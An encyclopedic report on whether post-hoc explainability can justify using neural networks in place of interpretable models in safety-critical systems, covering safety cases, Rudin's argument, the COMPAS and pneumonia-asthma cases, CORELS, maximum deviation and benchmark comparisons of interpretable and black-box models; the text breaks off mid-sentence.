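# Can explainability justify using neural networks instead of interpretable models in safety-critical systems?

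## The models, the systems and the question

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, pacemakers and nuclear power plants. Engineers have long used software in such systems, and for most of that time programmers wrote every rule the software followed. With machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from training data instead. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) describes this change as a move from deduction to induction.

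Some trained models are short enough for a person to read, but others, especially neural networks, are usually far too large. Developers who choose a neural network for a safety-critical system have to justify the choice, and one common justification is that they can explain how the network behaves. Researchers, safety engineers and regulators disagree about whether that is enough, or whether the choice must rest on something else, such as test results, mathematical proof or the lack of a workable alternative.

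### Safety cases and the people who judge them

In many industries the justification takes the form of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The application and environment are essential because almost anything is unsafe if people use it in the wrong way, as Kelly (2003) remarks in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, using a house brick as an example.

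Kelly gives an example from the control system of a press. The developers claim that once the press has passed the point of no return in its stroke, it can close unintentionally only if a component fails. Their evidence is a fault tree, which sets out the combinations of events that could cause the accident, and the results of tests for that hazard. The argument connects this evidence to the claim. If every combination in the fault tree includes a failed component, and the tests revealed no other route to the accident, then the control logic will not close the press by itself. Kelly had reviewed real safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of such analysis but almost no explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument.

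The justification must convince the assessor. The IET's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors* describes the job as judging, independently of anyone who designs, develops or operates the system, whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. In British defence projects, a safety committee reviews the report that summarises the safety case, an official with delegated responsibility authorises it, and outside regulators may also have to approve it. Inspectors from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, judge whether nuclear safety cases are adequate.

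A United Nations forum approved rules on 24 June 2026 that also require a safety case for self-driving vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a national approval authority or a designated assessor will review the safety case, depending on the country. The binding version is still a draft, and in a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object.

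### A rule list beside a neural network

Suppose a hospital wants a monitor that alerts a nurse when a patient is about to deteriorate. The monitor receives the patient's oxygen saturation, breathing rate and age. Here are two invented models for the job. In the formulas, *s* is 100 minus the oxygen saturation percentage, *b* is breaths per minute, and *a* is age in decades.

| Rule list | Neural network |
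|---|---|
| If oxygen saturation is below 90%, alert. | First neuron: *h*₁ = max(0, 0.4*s* + 0.1*b* − 0.2*a* − 2) |
| Otherwise, if the patient breathes more than 25 times a minute and is over 65, alert. | Second neuron: *h*₂ = max(0, −0.1*s* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*a* − 5) |
| Otherwise, do not alert. | Alert if 0.9*h*₁ + 0.7*h*₂ is above 1.5. |

A neural network consists of connected layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule written as "max(0, …)". Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the data.

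Both models are three lines long, and anyone could work out by hand what either would do for a given patient. The difference appears when a doctor wants to know what the model does in general. She can read the rule list and see how it treats every possible patient. She can also see a gap in the rules. A 60-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 91% who is breathing 40 times a minute gets no alert, because the second rule covers only people over 65. She can rewrite that rule and know exactly which patients the change affects.

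The network does raise an alert for that 60-year-old, but it misses some other patients. A 90-year-old with a saturation of 89% who is breathing only six times a minute is gravely ill, yet the first neuron gives 1.2, the second gives zero, and the total of 1.08 is too low for an alert. For a 40-year-old with the same readings, the total is 1.98 and the network raises an alert. The difference comes from the weight of −0.2 on age in the first neuron. The second neuron has a weight of +0.2 on age, but this compensates only in patients who breathe fast enough to activate the second neuron.

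Few people would spot this by looking at the formulas. Finding it requires trying the right patient or working through the combinations of neurons that can be on or off. Two neurons have four combinations, and each further neuron can double the number. Networks that process camera images often have millions of weights, and a single frame of high-definition video contains more than six million values (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

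The doctor also cannot learn from the rule list how many deteriorating patients the monitor would miss in a year, or whether 90% is the best first cut-off. She needs patient data for that, and she could use the same data to evaluate the network just as well.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose the hospital runs one of the models on the records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 deteriorated.

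A model's sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom it raises an alert. If 100 patients deteriorate and the model raises an alert for 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.

Specificity is the share of the remaining patients for whom the model correctly raised no alert. If it raised false alerts for 90 of the 900, its specificity is 90%. Even so, more than half of the 170 alerts that nurses had to answer were false.

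The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) applies to models that produce a score, as the network does before it compares its total with 1.5. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 1 means that every patient who deteriorated scored higher than every patient who did not, and guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

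Lowering the network's cut-off raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, while its AUC stays the same. A high AUC therefore does not determine where to put the cut-off, which depends on the harm each kind of error does. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. If it misses one, it may enter a junction at speed. If it reacts to a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, it may brake sharply on the main carriageway and cause a crash.

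Measuring a model in this way counts as validation only if the test data are independent of the training data and represent the conditions of use. If the patients on the ward differ from those in the records, which engineers call distribution shift, the model may not perform as measured.

### Interpretability, transparency and explanation

An interpretable model's own form lets a person follow how it turns inputs into outputs. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) lists some types that actuaries widely accept as interpretable: linear models, ordinary decision trees, and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. A black box is a model too complicated for people to follow. The term can also mean a model whose owner keeps its workings secret, but such a model may be simple, in which case the problem is lack of access.

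Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call a model transparent if people understand how it actually works. They suggest testing this by asking whether a person could take the inputs and produce the same outputs in a reasonable time. The test is rather lenient, since the two-neuron network passes it even though its treatment of very old patients is far from obvious. A whole system can also be transparent when the models inside it are opaque. Ward and Habli describe a system from the AI company DeepMind in which one neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Nobody has interpreted either network, but clinicians can inspect the map, and the order of the steps resembles how they work.

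A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. A global explanation covers the whole model, often by using a simpler model that imitates it. For the hospital's network, this might be a short decision tree that gives the same answer for 95% of patients. A local explanation covers one decision, and might show that breathing rate contributed most to the alert for the patient in bed four. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. The tree's fidelity is imperfect because its answer differs from the network's for 5% of patients, who could well include the 90-year-old.

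Ward and Habli expect developers to want mostly global explanations, which help them find weaknesses in the design, and users to want local ones. When an explanation is needed depends on the system. A diagnostic tool may have to give the doctor an explanation with every diagnosis, whereas a self-driving car may need to supply one only after an incident.

These explanations describe the model, not how the world works. "The score was low because the patient is 90" is true of the network but medically wrong. Someone who knows the model's workings can find the mistake only by comparing them with what doctors know. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) bases its terms on this difference. In that paper, interpretability concerns a model's inner workings, and explainability is the ability to map those workings onto existing scientific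 knowledge.

Other papers use these words differently. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026), interpretability gives insight into the data and explainability into the model. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that neither term has an agreed technical definition and treats them as synonyms. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines interpretability separately for data, models and explanations. It adds a caution that applies to all these definitions: calling something interpretable or explainable does not guarantee fidelity, causal validity or any benefit to the user, and each of those needs its own evaluation.

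From here on, a model is "interpretable" if people can follow it from its own form, and any part of a model or system is "transparent" if people can inspect it in the same way. A model is "explainable" if someone can give a post-hoc explanation of it.

### Four justifications for choosing a network

Developers who prefer a neural network to an interpretable model can defend the choice in four ways:

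1. They can explain the network's behaviour.
2. They have tested the network and it performs well enough.
3. They have proved mathematically that the network has certain properties.
4. No interpretable model does the job.

Establishing one of these claims does not establish any of the others. For example, explaining a network's output does not show that the network performs well. The account above of why the hospital's network raises no alert for the 90-year-old is complete and exact, but the patient is still in danger. A hospital could also measure a network's sensitivity on 100,000 patients without anyone knowing how the network works.

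Formal verification has a similar limit. It proves that a model satisfies a precisely stated property for every input in a given range. Engineers often try to prove that small changes in the input never change the answer. A monitor that never raises an alert has this property but is useless.

The claim that no interpretable model works well enough concerns the alternatives to the network rather than the network itself. It could be true even if the network is too dangerous to use, in which case the right decision may be to use neither. Excellent test results for the network don't establish the claim, since a rule list might have done equally well. To support it, developers have to seriously try to build an interpretable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explained black boxes, doubts that they often try.

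The UK Ministry of Defence gives the most weight to deductive arguments, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, less to inductive arguments, which extrapolate from the evidence, and the least to expert judgement. A formal proof therefore ranks first, though only for the property it proves, and test results rank second. An engineer's opinion that an explanation looks sensible is mostly expert judgement, which ranks last.

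"Explainability" is ambiguous in another way that matters for the choice. A developer who promises to explain a neural network may mean explaining its behaviour, such as why it raised an alert for a certain patient, or explaining why the team chose it. For example, the team may have built a rule list, found that it missed 30 of every 100 deteriorating patients where the network missed 12, and decided that the difference outweighed the loss of readability. A safety case needs this second kind of explanation whatever type of model the team chooses, and engineers can give it even for a complete black box. Paterson and colleagues' templates for safety arguments separate the choice of model type from test results and formal proof. They support that choice with the model development log, where developers record their decisions and the reasons for them. Those reasons can justify preferring the network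 even if the log doesn't explain how the network reaches its answers.

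## The case for preferring interpretable models

Rudin thinks many developers never try to build an interpretable model because they assume a black box will be more accurate. She disputes that assumption in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

### Rudin's argument

Her argument runs as follows:

1. An interpretable model is often as accurate as a black box, particularly when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure.
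2. Post-hoc explanations of a black box do not match what it computes, or they leave out too much to be useful.
3. People struggle to combine a black box's output with information that the model never received.
4. A complicated model with many inputs gives people more chances to make mistakes.
5. Therefore, whoever wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should have to show that no interpretable model performs as well.

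The claim about accuracy comes partly from Rudin's own work on New York City's electricity grid, where she helped predict failures from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained far more by using its models to find and correct faults in the data, then retraining. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset leaves out this step, so it understates the benefit of an interpretable model.

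Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which suggests that many different models fit the data almost as well as the best one. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The set is more likely to include a simple model if it is large and varied. This is a conjecture about what often happens, and a particular task may have no such model.

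Rudin argues that if a readable explanation matched the black box perfectly, developers could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. Any explanation worth having alongside the black box must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin concludes that the user cannot trust the black box either, but this goes too far, since the user may have test results to rely on.

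An explanation can reproduce every answer a model gives and still be wrong about the reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS scores using race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that never receives it.

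Other explanations give too little detail. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

The point about outside information also comes from the courts. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. A judge who cannot see how much age or past offences added to the score has no basis for deciding how much anything else should add. A nurse with the hospital monitor described earlier would face the same difficulty if she knew that a patient had just received a drug that slows breathing. She can see from the rule list that slow breathing never triggers an alert, but she cannot tell from the network's score alone whether the network has accounted for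 it.

### How often a form contains an error

Rudin illustrates the risk of human error with the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 items. If each item independently has a 1% chance of being filled in wrong, the probability that all 130 are right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 0.27, so about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reported that a simple linear formula predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does with its 137 items. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six of those items and that most of the rest assess what help a person needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accepted that the COMPAS score for violent reoffending uses at most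 26.

| Inputs that affect the score | Forms with at least one relevant error |
|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 3 | 3% |

Fewer inputs mean fewer errors, but Rudin's figure is far too high if equivant is right. The calculation also leaves out how much each error affects the prediction. A model with three inputs depends heavily on each of them, so one wrong digit in a person's age can reverse its prediction, while the same mistake may barely change the output of a model with 130 inputs.

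### The burden of proof and two proposals

Rudin suggests two rules that lawmakers could adopt for high-stakes decisions. The first would ban deploying a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She compares selling a black box in those circumstances to false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether any gain in accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

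The ban would still allow the team whose rule list missed 30 of every 100 deteriorating patients, and whose network missed 12, to use the network unless someone produced a readable model that also missed only 12. The duty to report would require the team to publish both figures. Explaining how the network behaves would not satisfy either rule.

Both rules depend on someone making a real effort with the interpretable model. Rudin observes that researchers publishing a new algorithm have an incentive to tune competing algorithms badly, and a company selling a black box has the same incentive. She expects the fear of criticism to keep companies careful. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from working in areas where machine learning would help.

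### COMPAS and the three-rule model

Rudin's main exhibit is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It consists of three rules and a default:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
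- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and anyone can use it for free, whereas courts pay for COMPAS and cannot publish its formula.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to find the rule list *f* that minimises

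(share of training cases that *f* misclassifies) + *λ* × (number of rules in *f*).

The number *λ* is the penalty for each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Suppose the best list of three rules misclassifies 340 of 1,000 people and the best list of four misclassifies 335. The three-rule list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the four-rule list scores 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so CORELS selects the three-rule list over the four-rule list because its score is lower.

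There are too many possible rule lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and abandons any opening rules that cannot lead to a better list than the best one found so far. For example, if that list scores 0.37 (lower is better) and two opening rules already misclassify 360 of the 1,000 people, every list that starts with those two rules will score at least 0.38, which is 0.36 for the errors plus a 0.02 penalty for the two rules. CORELS therefore discards all of those lists at once. When it has examined or ruled out every list, it can certify that none scores better than the best one it found.

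Such a certificate would help with the burden of proof. A team that claims no rule list is good enough can usually point only to its own failed attempts, and a sceptic can always reply that it should have tried harder. With a certificate, the team can show that the best possible list for its training data and choice of *λ* still falls short. The certificate does not cover performance on new patients or other kinds of interpretable model, such as scoring systems.

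The formula also counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which would be dangerous in the hospital. If 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, a monitor that never raises an alert is wrong for 100 of them. One that misses only 20 of the 100 but raises 90 false alerts is wrong for 110, so the formula would rank it below the monitor that never raises an alert. Angelino and colleagues note that developers could weight the two errors differently, but their paper does not work this out.

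The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks, because COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. It is a black box only because its workings are secret, whereas the developers of a neural network for a car can examine every weight in it. A more relevant result is that, on the same arrest data, rule lists from CORELS matched random forests, which combine many decision trees and are too complicated to read.

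Rudin and colleagues value the three-rule list for predicting arrests because anyone can criticise it. For example, the list predicts an arrest for a 21-year-old woman with two prior offences but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record, and a reader can find that oddity in a minute. They do not recommend that courts use the list.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known argument for interpretable models in medicine comes from a mid-1990s research project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. On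 another dataset their lead was about 0.02.

One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have discharged the patients who most needed treatment.

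The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk. They knew how to correct this, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also receive especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead because, although it had learned the same association, they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

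Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a more flexible kind of readable model. It computes a risk score as

score = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *β*₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability, so a baseline of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to about 23% or more.

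The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests. The comparison included no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) says that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and it revealed two others that nobody had noticed in the original project: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for similar reasons.

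The philosopher Alex John London argues instead that the prediction was correct, because asthma patients who receive standard care are less likely to die. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who can safely go without that care. Every patient's outcome in the records depends on treatment, and if the data had included the treatments, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. London wants developers to establish which decision a dataset can support, test the model for that decision, and allow no other use. He adds that people using readable models may mistake a pattern they can see for a cause they can act on.

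Caruana accepts much of this. He says the same model would suit an insurer who wants to forecast deaths, a point he repeats in slides for a talk (Caruana, 2022). But he thinks people need to see what a model has learned before they can judge whether it suits a given use.

London's remedy is hard to apply here. To test whether the model can be used to decide which patients to send home, researchers would need to know what happens to asthma patients who go home, and withholding care to find out would be unethical. More records of the usual kind would not help, because a model that has learned the asthma pattern scores better on them. Someone has to notice that the records don't show what would happen to these patients at home, either by thinking about how hospitals produced the records or by reading a model.

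Researchers in the 1990s noticed the asthma pattern by reading a set of rules that they never put into use. The case therefore strongly supports training a readable model on the same data, but it does not prove that the model in use must be readable. However, those rules did not reveal the pattern for chest pain, and a network may well have learned other patterns that the readable model did not learn. Correcting a readable model is also not straightforward. The records do not show how much asthma would raise the risk without treatment, so the new weight has to come from expert judgement.

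### Inspecting the model itself

Another reason for safety engineers to want readable models is that many of their established checks require someone to read the software. In a walkthrough, for example, colleagues go through a program step by step and look for mistakes. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, recommends walkthroughs and inspections among dozens of other methods.

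Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, worked out how many of these methods engineers could still use with machine learning. They weighted each method 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then averaged the usable share of the total weight over the standard's four levels of risk.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
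|---|---|---|
| Full specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |
| No specification, readable model | 50% | 52% |

Engineers with an unreadable model can still run nearly all the recommended tests, but they lose about three-quarters of the methods for checking the design and code. These figures count methods in a standard intended for hand-written programs. They do not measure how many dangerous faults each method would find, or how well people spot errors in a model they can read.

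Salay and Czarnecki argue that reading a model can help even when nobody can write a full specification. For example, people can recognise a pedestrian without being able to list the exact conditions that make something a pedestrian, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector.

They propose that developers first ask whether they need machine learning at all. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely, so they should program it in the ordinary way, whereas a system has to learn to "detect pedestrians" from examples. For tasks that require learning, developers should choose the most interpretable model that is expressive enough for the task and justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. Like Rudin, they place the burden of proof on developers who want to use a less interpretable model. Their proposal also allows a neural network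 if simpler models cannot recognise pedestrians.

### Computing how far a model can stray

Readable models also make some calculations easier. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose comparing a new model with a reference model that people already trust, and finding the input for which the two differ most. They call the size of that difference the maximum deviation:

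maximum deviation = max over all *x* in *C* of *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)).

In this formula, *f* is the new model, *f*₀ is the trusted one, *D* measures the difference between their outputs, and *C* is the set of all inputs the model could receive, however unlikely.

For example, suppose a hospital trusts a model that puts the risk of deterioration at 0.80 if a patient's oxygen saturation is below 90%, and at 0.10 otherwise. A new model gives 0.70 to anyone who breathes more than 25 times a minute. It gives everyone else 0.90 if their saturation is below 85%, and 0.15 if it is not. The trusted model sorts patients into two groups and the new one into three, so there are six combinations to check:

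| | More than 25 breaths (new model: 0.70) | 25 or fewer, saturation below 85% (new model: 0.90) | 25 or fewer, saturation 85% or more (new model: 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation below 90% (trusted model: 0.80) | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.65** |
| Saturation 90% or more (trusted model: 0.10) | 0.60 | impossible | 0.05 |

Five subtractions are enough to compare the two models for every possible patient. The maximum deviation is 0.65, for patients who breathe at most 25 times a minute and have a saturation of at least 85% but below 90%. The new model treats them as fairly safe, which should alarm a doctor. Another deviation, 0.60, is nearly as large but may be an improvement, since the trusted model ignores rapid breathing.

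Wei and colleagues likewise treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger. They compared a small decision tree for approving mortgages with a more flexible additive model. The two models differed greatly on applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income. The additive model favoured some of them because they had asked for preapproval, but an expert might well side with the tree. In another group, the tree gave everyone the same score while the additive model marked down the weaker applications, and an expert might prefer the additive model.

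A program can calculate the largest deviation exactly and quickly for decision trees. The calculation is also fast for many additive models, because the program can find the highest and lowest points of each curve separately and add them up. For large collections of trees, it gives upper and lower limits on the largest deviation. Wei and colleagues leave a tailored method for neural networks to future work. Developers can search for large deviations by testing a network on many inputs, but they may miss the largest one.

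A post-hoc explanation does not solve this problem. Suppose a readable model *g* imitates the network *f*. For the usual ways of measuring difference,

*D*(*f*, *f*₀) ≤ *D*(*f*, *g*) + *D*(*g*, *f*₀).

Developers can compute how much the imitation *g* differs from the trusted model. They would also need a limit on how much the network differs from *g* for every possible input. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees such a limit. An imitation that agrees with the network for 95% of patients could differ from it by any amount for the other 5%.

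Maximum deviation also requires a trustworthy reference. If the reference has a dangerous gap, a new model with the same gap will show no deviation there. Nobody has a simple model of correct driving in general, although Wei and colleagues suggest using simple references for particular situations, such as a rule to stop or turn when there is an obstacle ahead.

### Where the argument applies

Most of Rudin's examples concern decisions about individual people, such as bail, credit and medical risk, where the inputs are a modest number of meaningful facts and a person has time to consider the result. Two of her premises hardly apply to automatic braking, because no one enters the camera image by hand or weighs the output against outside information before the car brakes. The arguments from inspection and maximum deviation do apply to machines, particularly to controllers that rely on a few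 sensor readings.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. She points to a neural network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Her collaborators found such networks about as accurate as the ordinary networks they started from, though harder to train. The comparisons are part of the computation, unlike a post-hoc explanation. But the network still uses many unreadable layers to determine what counts as a resemblance, and a person could not work out its answer by hand.

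Rudin can call this network interpretable because she defines the word broadly. She says an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with something known about the subject. She includes models with only light restrictions, such as a risk score that cannot fall when a certain input rises. A network with millions of weights could meet that condition. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes task that needs a complete black box, but with a definition this broad it is hard to imagine one.

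The benefits of interpretability depend on a much narrower definition than this broad one. A judge who knows that a network's score never falls as the number of past offences rises still doesn't know how much to add for a serious crime. Engineers cannot follow that network's calculations step by step, and the quick calculation of maximum deviation does not work on it. The claim that accuracy need not suffer is easiest to defend for lightly restricted models, while the other advantages belong mainly to short rule lists, small trees and additive models. A regulator who adopted Rudin's ban would have to decide which of these models count as interpretable before anyone could tell whether a given network broke the law.

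## Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Researchers can test Rudin's claim about accuracy by comparing interpretable and black-box models on the same data. The results for tables of meaningful inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, differ greatly from those for images.

### Tables of meaningful inputs

The most accurate interpretable model for tabular data is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It is a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records, and it shows the effect of each input as a curve and the joint effect of some pairs of inputs as a heat map. It is usually compared with boosted trees, which programs such as LightGBM build by adding small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Boosted trees are a black box because the model sums thousands of trees, which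 is too many for a person to follow even though each tree is readable on its own.

Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, compared EBM with LightGBM on 32 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. The average AUC was 0.895 for EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM, even though they tuned LightGBM for each task and left EBM at its default settings. They were promoting a third model of their own, so they had no reason to favor EBM.

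EBM did worse on 35 tasks that involved predicting a number. Its average rank among the three models was 2.71, compared with 1.49 for LightGBM. Ranks don't show how far apart the models were, and the gap was sometimes small. For house prices around Seattle, EBM's typical error was about $105,300 and LightGBM's was about $100,600.

EBM cannot represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs at once. Cheon and colleagues created artificial data in which the answer was the product of five or six inputs, and EBM did no better than always guessing the average. Their own model can represent such effects, and they can split it exactly into curves for single inputs, heat maps for pairs, and a remainder that nobody can plot. Deleting the remainder raised the error by a median of only 4.1% on the 35 real tasks, but the error more than tripled on a task about a naval propulsion plant. A team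 could use the same method to check whether its task needs more than pairs of inputs before claiming that no readable model is good enough.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two types of model, covering 430 datasets, and found that neither consistently performed better. The researchers who made the comparisons preferred the neural network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, and gave no clear verdict on most of the rest.

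This supports readable models less than it seems to, because most of the networks were tiny. Among those whose size the papers reported, the median network had 21 parameters, not counting its input layer. The results also depended heavily on who did the comparison. For comparisons that used AUC, differences between papers accounted for 97% of the variation that remained after Doohan and colleagues adjusted for dataset size, subject area and similar factors. Some of the differences between papers may reflect how carefully each team tuned each model, which Rudin warned about.

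Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. After tuning both groups extensively, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Accuracy therefore does not always require a black box, although one may still be more accurate on a particular dataset.

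*TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that ranks many models on the same datasets, reports a less favourable result for interpretable models. The figures below are for versions that the organisers tuned and then combined into ensembles.

| Model | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
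| EBM | Additive model with pairs | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear | Weighted sum of inputs | 919 | 30.6% |

The Elo rating summarises how often a model beats the others. With a lead of 240 points, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 80% of datasets. The last column shows how much lower the best model's error was than the listed model's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets.

A model can win often but only by small margins. Suppose error means 1 minus AUC, and EBM reaches an AUC of 0.900 on some task. With the average gaps in the table, the best model would reach about 0.914 and LightGBM about 0.907. LightGBM would rank about 7 more pairs of patients correctly out of every 1,000 than EBM, and whether that matters depends on which patients they are.

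The best black boxes have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that developers train in advance on huge numbers of datasets, often artificial ones. A hospital gives it the records of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patient's record, and the network makes its prediction without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena rankings from late October 2026. The leading tabular foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957, against 1,411 for LightGBM, so it should beat LightGBM on about 96% of TabArena's datasets.

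Its lead is smaller on BeyondArena, a broader collection of 142 datasets in which some test cases come from new groups or later dates. The ratings there imply that it would beat LightGBM on about 82% of classification tasks and 87% of tasks that involve predicting a number. If EBM still trails LightGBM, the gap between the best interpretable model and the best black box has grown since 2025. These models are also harder to follow than ordinary networks, because every prediction depends on all the past patients in the input as well as the network's weights.

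Smaller readable models tend to be less accurate than EBM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets but included no black-box models. EBM came first overall. For predicting numbers, it clearly beat decision trees and linear models, but short formulas found by a search program did about as well. For yes-or-no outcomes, most methods performed too similarly to rank consistently, and no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best, so a team has to try several.

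Billa and colleagues also tested sparse trees built by an algorithm that searches for the best possible small tree. These were slightly less accurate than ordinary decision trees but had far fewer branches, and finding them took about 100 times as long.

Scoring systems, which assign whole-number points to facts such as "over 65" and add them up, are even more restricted than EBMs. A scoring system is an additive model with coarse steps, so an EBM can represent nearly any scoring system that uses the same inputs, but a scoring system can't represent most EBMs. With plenty of data, a scoring system can at best roughly match an EBM's accuracy, but with little data, its simplicity may help by preventing it from fitting chance patterns in the sample.

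### Why a simple model often exists

If so many tasks have an accurate readable model, there should be a reason. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, calls the existence of such models almost magical, but they also have a mathematical argument based on the Rashomon set. If *L*(*f*) is the average error of model *f*, and *f** is the best model of a given type, the Rashomon set contains every model of that type for which

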